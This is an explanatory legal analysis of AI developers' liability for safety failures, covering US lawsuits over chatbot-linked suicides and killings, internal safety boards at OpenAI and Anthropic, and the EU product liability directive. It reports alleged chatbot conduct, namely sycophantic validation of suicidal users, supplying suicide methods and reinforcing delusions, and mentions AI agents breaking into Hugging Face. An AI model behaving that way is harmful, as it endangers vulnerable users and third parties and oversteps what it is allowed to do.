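# Legal liability of AI developers for safety failures, and how internal safety boards affect it

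## Who can sue an AI developer, and what a safety board is

An AI developer's legal liability is its obligation to answer in court, usually by paying money, for harm connected with the systems it builds. "AI developer" here means a company that trains AI models and offers them to others, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most claims against these companies rely on areas of law much older than AI: accidents and defective products, consumer protection, securities law and corporate law. Each has its own tests and remedies, so a developer can win under one and lose under another over the same event.

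Some developers have set up safety boards, which are standing bodies inside the company or attached to it that review whether its systems are safe. They matter to liability because many of these claims depend on what the company knew about a danger and what it did next. A safety board is one place where people in the company learn about dangers and decide, or put off deciding, what to do.

### The four groups of claimants

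If a chatbot encourages a user in a dangerous plan and the user dies, four different plaintiffs (parties who sue) could go to court over the death.

The user's family could sue for its own loss, as any injured person could. Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products. To win under it, the family must show that the chatbot had a defect that caused the death. To win a negligence claim, the family must show that the developer owed the user reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to take it. A family that wins gets compensation for losses such as lost income and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes especially bad conduct.

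Public authorities, mainly state attorneys general, sue on behalf of the public, usually under consumer protection statutes. They must show that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, but they often do not need to prove that any particular person lost money. They can win civil penalties, which add up quickly when a court counts each violation separately, and an injunction, a court order to change what the company does. Attorneys general also supervise nonprofits. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

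An investor who bought shares before the death became public, and lost money when the price fell, has a different claim, over what the company told the market. In an ordinary securities fraud case, the investor must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it did so intentionally or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Buyers in a public offering have an easier case to prove when the offering documents themselves were false, because they don't have to show intent. That rule now applies to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors who win receive money for their losses, usually through a class action, in which a few investors sue for everyone in the same position.

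A shareholder can also bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the corporation's behalf, usually claiming that its own directors or officers harmed it by breaching their duties. The shareholder normally has to show first why the board of directors should not decide whether to sue. Any money recovered goes to the corporation, not the shareholder. Such a suit can test how well a safety board did its job, and it can also lead to creating or changing one, because settlements often include changes to how the board of directors works.

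### How an American civil case runs

A case starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, a document that alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (the equivalent in California's state courts is a "demurrer"). Before any evidence is tested, the judge then decides whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy.

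If the claim survives, the case moves into discovery, where each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. This is often the most uncomfortable stage for a developer because its internal emails and safety reviews can come out. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. At trial, a jury or judge decides the facts. The standard in most civil claims is which side's account is more likely true than not. The loser can appeal, but appeal courts mostly review for legal errors and seldom decide the facts again.

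Most cases never get to trial, because the parties settle or a judge ends the case first. So most of what the public hears about AI lawsuits comes from the early stages, and news reports tend to blur events that prove very different things:

- An allegation proves only that a plaintiff has made it. A complaint may quote real chat logs or real emails, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose which ones.
- A ruling that a claim may proceed settles a question of law: these facts, if true, could make the developer liable. It is no finding that they are true. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts, though other judges may find it persuasive.
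- A settlement shows that both sides preferred a certain price to an uncertain trial. Defendants usually deny wrongdoing when they settle, and the sum can reflect legal bills and bad publicity as much as fault.
- A verdict is a finding on evidence that both sides had the chance to attack. It is the strongest of these on the facts, but it concerns one case, and the trial judge or an appeal court can still reduce it or throw it out.

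Unlike a verdict, a published appeal decision sets a rule that lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. A developer may therefore care more about an appeal over a modest sum than about a large jury award.

Dismissals need to be read with the same care, because a judge who dismisses a complaint has often found only that the plaintiff pleaded it badly, and will let the plaintiff amend it.

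### Who holds power inside a corporation

Shareholders elect a corporation's directors, who form the board. The board oversees the business, approves the largest decisions, and hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers run the company day to day. A board can hand part of its work to a committee of a few directors. When an injured person, an attorney general or an investor sues, the main defendant is normally the corporation, but a derivative suit targets its directors or officers.

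Startups often modify this scheme in favor of their investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms typically take board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. These give the firms influence over the choice of managers, the budget and any sale of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each departed from that model, citing safety or another public good as a reason.

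A board may also have formal power over a company without being able to use it effectively. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and on November 22 Altman returned under a new board. A safety board with the formal power to halt a release may face similar resistance. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee.

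### What a safety framework contains

Safety boards at AI companies usually work from a safety framework, a published document in which the developer lists the dangers it tests for and explains what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a fairly typical example, covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

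The framework also covers how staff measure capabilities, what they must write down and who makes decisions. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

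OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to show how its practices line up with California's and the European Union's rules. It kept the older framework as the foundation. The new document adds harmful manipulation and loss of human control to the list of risks, and it adds procedures for responding to incidents, reporting on each model and revising the document itself.

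The two texts set different thresholds for serious harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later document includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A single user's death is far below both thresholds, so the framework's definition of severe harm often won't cover the death a plaintiff is suing over. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms.

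Frameworks also change, so a court may have to ask which version was in force on the day of the harm. In August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework* because its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold. Lawyers could argue over whether such a rewrite is careful planning or a way to avoid being held to the original standard.

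### Three kinds of safety board

A safety board's powers depend mostly on its members' position in the corporate chain of command. They may be directors, managers who answer to the chief executive, or outsiders who help choose the directors.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of directors. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024, he left and the committee gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the new version as an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

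The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, and must remain so under commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is more power than the committee had under the *Preparedness Framework* six months earlier, when it could review decisions and demand reports but the board held the power to reverse decisions. Kolter cannot sit on the operating company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

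The membership has changed slightly. In 2024 the members were Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and a year later Fortune (2025) reported four members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists all four as directors of the Foundation, and in 2026 Inside Philanthropy listed D'Angelo, the only remaining member of the board that fired Altman, as a committee member. The newest member is Paul Christiano, a researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021 and has since advised the US government on AI testing. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on September 9 that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI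 to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to claim later that nobody had raised the risk.

The committee can consider a wider range of risks than the framework's thresholds cover. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune carried, that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". The article gave a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example of a product the committee could hold back. This puts the committee's work much closer to the facts of an ordinary injury suit.

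The Safety Advisory Group, also at OpenAI, is a body of managers, whom OpenAI describes as leaders from across the company. Altman, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The *Preparedness Framework* does not name them. The group sees more technical detail than any of OpenAI's other safety bodies. Before a release that falls under the framework, it reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

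OpenAI's safety group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, may accept the remaining risk, and may act without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, so an executive who overrules the group will probably leave a record of it.

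By November 2026 the process had more checkpoints. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a safety review before advancing to each new stage, the Safety Advisory Group can review the results, and the directors' committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also have a third oversight body. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired addressed an open letter to the committee, the advisory group and a "Mission Advisory Council". Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that all three bodies are responsible for overseeing safety.

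Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust already form a majority. Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. As of July 2026 it had four, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; and Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Shah chaired the trust in October, when Anthropic published the filing for its share sale.

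The trust cannot directly stop a particular model. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To block a launch against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to give the order. That could change the company's direction over some months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week. The trust does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the trustees' knowledge of a given model probably depends on what the company and its directors show them.

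Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the October filing, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's appointment to the board gave the trust's directors their majority.

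## Product liability for AI models in American courts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself that April. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used. The first four claims in their *First Amended Complaint* rest on product liability theories. Two are for strict liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over missing warnings, and the other two are for negligence on the same grounds.

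Strict liability attracts plaintiffs because they don't have to prove carelessness. A developer can answer a negligence claim by arguing that it took reasonable care, citing its testing and its safety board. Reasonable care is not a complete defense to strict liability, although plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot counts as a product. In a strict liability case, the safety board's work matters mostly as evidence of which safer designs the developer considered and which dangers it knew about. State law governs most of these questions, so ChatGPT could count as a product in Florida but not in California.

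### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). Each family keeps its own case, but one judge handles the questions they share, including discovery disputes. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) does not decide whether ChatGPT is safe. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination can delay a family's case. Murphy froze most activity in all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over.

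The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In the other three, the plaintiffs are suing over largely psychological harm to themselves. Such harm would make a product claim harder in some states. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because New York requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

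The litigation has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told a July 2026 hearing that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and wrote that the litigation could last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, approved four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, a step that normally comes well before the first trials, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the original petition, announced three more suits in San Francisco. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI the same week, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

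### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas and words. In the well-known case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating the wrong ones. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the harm came from the book's content. The court said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them more like a compass than a book, and it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. A chatbot resembles both a book and a tool, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it is a product.

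Lawyers cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* more often than any other ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to simulated characters. He became attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after a last exchange with it. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. They moved to dismiss, arguing among other things that the app was a service, not a product.

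Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead in her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21. She separated Garcia's complaints about the app's design from those about what the characters wrote. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

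Conway drew on a 2022 Florida ruling that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case said the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him, so his claim didn't depend on any idea the app conveyed. Sewell, however, was harmed through words. Conway addressed this difference by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, since almost any harmful content on any app is possible only because of some design choice.

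In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, called the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He would limit product liability to tangible things. His objection is strong for a character's tone or personality but weaker for defects such as a missing reporting button, which carries no message. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the Constitution bars the government from requiring them. A month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which makes that argument harder to sustain.

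Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while the defense lawyers writing in Mondaq described the question as still open. The law firm Winston & Strawn read the ruling more narrowly, as holding that the app is a product only where the alleged defect lies in its design. This reading fits the text best, though Conway was applying only Florida law and ruling on a motion to dismiss. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

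Conway's ruling on Google could matter more to the large developers. Garcia alleged that Google supplied the underlying model and the computing infrastructure. Conway allowed the claim that this made Google the manufacturer of a component part, like a company that makes brakes for someone else's car. A component maker is liable if its own part was defective, or if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product. Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between Google and the app's maker, and ordinary paid access to a model might not count as substantial participation. Goldman's warning that any developer whose model runs inside another company's app might now be strictly liable for what the app does therefore probably overstates the ruling's reach.

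Google's own safety work also counted against it. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot Character's founders had worked on there, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had also researched the dangers to users. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character was distributing a defective product. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not yet consider evidence of later fixes, which might have changed the result.

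OpenAI's court filings in San Francisco describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*. A 2023 ruling supports OpenAI's position. The judge in charge of California's coordinated social media cases held that the platforms were not products for product liability purposes, but allowed the negligence claims to continue. A federal judge in California handling similar suits that year instead considered individual features and found some close enough to tangible goods to support a product claim. If Judge Schulman follows the state ruling, the ChatGPT plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

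### Two tests for a defective design

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT's design was dangerous, not that their son received a faulty copy. They said in their suit that the chatbot was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most harmful thoughts, Courthouse News reported.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways for plaintiffs to prove a design defect. One is the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors decide this largely from their own experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the test to products and accidents that ordinary users know enough about to judge. The test does not apply, for example, to how a car's frame should bend in an unusual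 collision.

Under the consumer expectations test, the families can argue that a parent who lets a teenager use a homework helper does not expect it to discuss methods of suicide with him, and that this expectation requires no technical knowledge. OpenAI can reply that few people have a settled idea of how a language model should behave over hundreds of messages with someone in distress, especially if he says he is writing fiction. As more people read about chatbots and suicide, ordinary users may also come to expect less safety, which could make the same design harder to call defective.

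A design is defective under the risk-utility test if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what that alternative would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states leave the burden on the plaintiff and require proof of a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015. How much a plaintiff has to prove can therefore depend on the state where the suit is filed.

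**Sycophantic design.** Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often rate agreeable answers higher. In their petition in the San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers blame this tendency in combination with other features: a memory that keeps intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and constant availability. They argue that this combination can make a vulnerable person dependent on a companion that never disagrees.

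The obvious alternative is a model that pushes back more, and OpenAI's own conduct suggests one was feasible. In April 2025 it found an update to GPT-4o too flattering and returned users to an earlier version within days. This evidence would most help people harmed while the update was live. It helps the Raines less, because Adam died two weeks before the update came out, and OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to roughly the version he had been using. His parents would need to show that a model even less sycophantic than that was practical at the time.

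**Long conversations.** The Raines also say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint alleges that the company could identify dangerous exchanges, direct users to help and flag messages for human review, and that it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Blocking those requests is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a chat, but weaker evidence that it could tell when to do so, because a request for song lyrics is visible in one message, while a crisis may emerge over weeks.

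OpenAI published a post on the day of the suit acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. That supports the claim that length itself is a danger. A plaintiff could propose a limit on session length, or a separate system that rereads the whole conversation at intervals. The second seems more promising, since a person in crisis can open a new chat when the first one ends.

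These alternatives have drawbacks that a jury would have to weigh. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the petition. A detector that wrongly interrupted one in a thousand of them each week would cut off more than 700,000 people, including some lonely or frightened people whom the chat was helping. Human review would also expose private conversations to strangers. OpenAI could reduce the harm by offering a crisis line before ending a conversation, and a jury might accept many false alarms to prevent a few deaths.

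A more basic difficulty is that engineers often cannot trace a particular answer to a particular design decision. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* raises this as a reason why the usual defect analysis may not fit language models. This is a problem for a plaintiff who wants to explain why ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence, but less so for one who claims that the model tends to give harmful replies. Experts could run two versions of a model through the same long conversation hundreds of times and compare how often each encourages self-harm. A large difference would show that one design was more dangerous, even if nobody could explain any single reply.

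A safety board's records could help either side in this comparison. If they showed that the board discussed an automatic cut-off and management rejected it, the family would have good evidence that the idea was available. The same records might also contain OpenAI's best explanation of why the cut-off would have done more harm than good.

### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker did not warn people about a danger. In California, a plaintiff who brings a failure-to-warn claim under strict liability must show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. This requirement makes the claim similar to negligence, and makes internal safety reviews matter more here than in other strict liability claims.

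ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, but the notice does not cover emotional dependence or safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer. A Mondaq commentary on the social media litigation predicts that plaintiffs will rely more heavily on failure-to-warn claims against AI companies than they did against social media companies. There are many possible dangers to warn about, including the reinforcement of delusions, use by children and emotional dependency. Failure-to-warn claims also have a tactical advantage, because a court can require a notice without telling the developer what its chatbot may say.

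The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. The Garcia defendants argued that Megan Garcia should have to plead that she routinely monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway disagreed, and accepted her allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. This would have been harder to establish at trial, because under Florida law a plaintiff who ignored a product's existing warnings, or who already knew the risk, cannot claim that a missing warning caused the harm. Goldman asked whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning at all.

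Failure-to-warn claims are likely to be strongest for children, whose parents could have acted on a warning that reached them. They are harder to make for an adult who lives alone and has come to believe the chatbot is conscious, because a general on-screen notice may not change his mind, and he may ask the chatbot whether to believe the notice.

### Causation, suicide and crime

OpenAI's main defense against the Raines' claim is to dispute causation. Its court response blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to NBC News, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company has also said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

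One defense argument is that Adam would have died anyway because his distress had other causes. California's test is whether the defect was a substantial factor in the death, which it can be even if there were other causes. Chat logs give both sides unusually detailed evidence about causation. They show what the chatbot encouraged, but they may also show that the person was suicidal before the first relevant message.

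OpenAI also argues that the decision to die, or the misuse that came before it, is a new cause that ends the company's responsibility. Courts traditionally accepted this argument in suicide cases, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant could be liable if the injury produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, and that a defendant who intended serious mental distress could be liable on a weaker showing. Neither rule fits a chatbot neatly, since the families don't usually claim that OpenAI intended to cause distress.

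A maker has to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will get around safeguards. If jurors in California partly blame the user, they can reduce the award by the user's share of the fault and still make the company pay the rest. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

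Conway dealt with a related problem in the Florida case, because companies there normally have no legal duty to prevent the suicide of an adult or child unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. She found no custody, but held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control. The ruling concerned duty in negligence and relied on allegations that the defendants knew the dangers. It doesn't settle causation, but it shows that at least one judge did not think a suicide automatically ended the case.

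The causal chain is longer when a user harms someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in favor of the state one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused Soelberg's suicide was a partly different question from whether it caused Adams's death. His ruling concerned the overlap between the lawsuits, so it doesn't show how strong either claim is.

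Families of people killed and injured in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, similarly allege that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It moved to dismiss the amended versions on November 25. Whether a developer owes care to people who never used its product is mainly a question of negligence, but plaintiffs with a product claim must still prove that a different design would have changed what the shooter did, which is hard to do when the shooter had already decided to kill.

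### Section 230

Even a plaintiff who can prove all of this may face two defenses based on federal law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over their users' posts.

Section 230 appears to offer AI developers little protection. A platform can say that another person made a dangerous video posted by a user, but OpenAI's own model produces the words in ChatGPT's answers. A developer could argue that those words derive from other people's writing in the training data. The Mondaq commentary on social media calls that argument difficult to sustain when the model writes new text rather than reproducing a particular source. In 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI output, and Sam Altman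 appeared to distance AI companies from the law in Senate testimony. Neither remark binds a court, but Altman's would be awkward for OpenAI if it relied heavily on Section 230 now.

### The First Amendment

Developers have put more weight on the First Amendment. Even in a private lawsuit, a court order to pay damages for speech is an act of government and can violate the Constitution. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who said that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led their son to kill himself. Character Technologies relied on a long line of such cases about music, films and games, according to AEI's account of the company's motion. The company also argued that users have their own right to receive the text its characters produce.

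Conway accepted part of this argument. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the defendants had not explained how words strung together by a language model do so. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social media case, that an algorithm carrying out a human choice might have more protection than an AI making its own judgments.

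In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE called this analysis cursory. Goldman wrote more bluntly that words strung together are the very definition of speech. He seems right that it would be strange if a paragraph lost all protection because a model wrote it, particularly since the Constitution protects readers as well as writers. But the families could still have a case, because a chatbot, unlike a song that is the same for every listener, responds to one person who may have just told it he wants to die. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and four of the eight cases in the coordination petition allege a violation of that law. A developer would have a strong defense, since it is much harder to prove that a company acted deliberately than that its chatbot wrote something terrible.

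### What the social media verdict adds

The families' best recent support comes from a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars, and on June 9 the trial judge upheld the verdict. In the order, as quoted in Mondaq, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of any content on the platform. The judge had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. The judge also found that a Supreme Court decision protecting platforms' choices about content under the First Amendment did not control the case, because it had not considered harm from design. Meta says it expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

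The verdict does little to help plaintiffs answer OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The California court had already ruled that social media platforms were not products under strict product liability, so the jury's finding did not depend on that doctrine. Plaintiffs can still cite the verdict to show that a design claim can get past both federal defenses and persuade a jury.

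Section 230 protects AI developers less than it protects platforms, because the developers' own models write the harmful words. But developers may have a better First Amendment argument, because a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content. For example, endless scrolling can keep a teenager awake whatever the videos show, while sycophancy appears only in what the chatbot writes. Plaintiffs can answer that a sycophantic chatbot agrees with users whatever their views, so a court could require less sycophancy without favoring any opinion.

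Some of the new cases will test that answer. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after talking with ChatGPT. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that the chatbot made Mathias believe a character like his was bound to suffer. A claim based on those passages looks much like a complaint about philosophical ideas, which would not count as a product under Conway's ruling. A claim that ChatGPT should have noticed a child in danger and called in a human would be stronger, even though both claims rely on the same logs.

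### Bills that would settle the product question

Legislatures could decide whether AI is a product without waiting for the courts. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against developers, including for defective design and failure to warn. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so a new version would need another leading Democratic sponsor.

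The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model state bill in 2026 that has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. A state law that classified chatbots as products would defeat OpenAI's argument that it sells a service, at least in that state. Such a law could not override Section 230, which only Congress can amend, and neither Congress nor a state could remove a developer's First Amendment defense by statute.

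## Product liability in the European Union from December 2026

American courts still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) answers the question by listing software among the products it covers. The EU's 27 member states must each write the directive's rules into national law by December 9, 2026, so an injured person will sue in a national court under, say, German or Hungarian law.

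Liability is strict, so the claimant only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A safety board's records still matter because claimants can ask a court to order their disclosure, and a developer that refuses to disclose them faces a penalty.

### Which AI products the directive covers

EU laws open with recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules. Recitals don't bind courts as the articles do, but judges use them to interpret the articles. The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) name AI systems as software and treat software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. That rules out the argument OpenAI is making in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service. Free products also count if a business supplies them commercially. Open-source software is exempt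 only if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot's reply counts as "information", which the recitals exclude, along with the content of e-books and media files. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it carried a bad health tip. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to harmful advice from a chatbot. The claimant can answer that the reply comes from running the software, and that the recitals treat damage caused by running software as covered by the directive. Under the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should also remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

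The new rules apply only to products placed on the EU market or put into service there after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, so lawyers will have to establish which model the claimant used and when it was released. An update to an older model brings the model under the new rules only if the update is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the level of risk. A developer's risk assessment could therefore affect which law applies.

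### Who is liable

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. If an app runs on another company's model, an injured user can claim against both companies, provided the model itself was defective and made the app defective. This is easier than the claim Megan Garcia brought against Google in Florida, because the user does not have to show that the model's developer took part in building the app. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions.

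A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, for example by retraining it for medical advice, becomes a manufacturer when it offers the result to others. If the developer is American, its importer or its authorized representative in the EU is also liable. Terms of service cannot exclude or limit this liability.

### What makes an AI system defective

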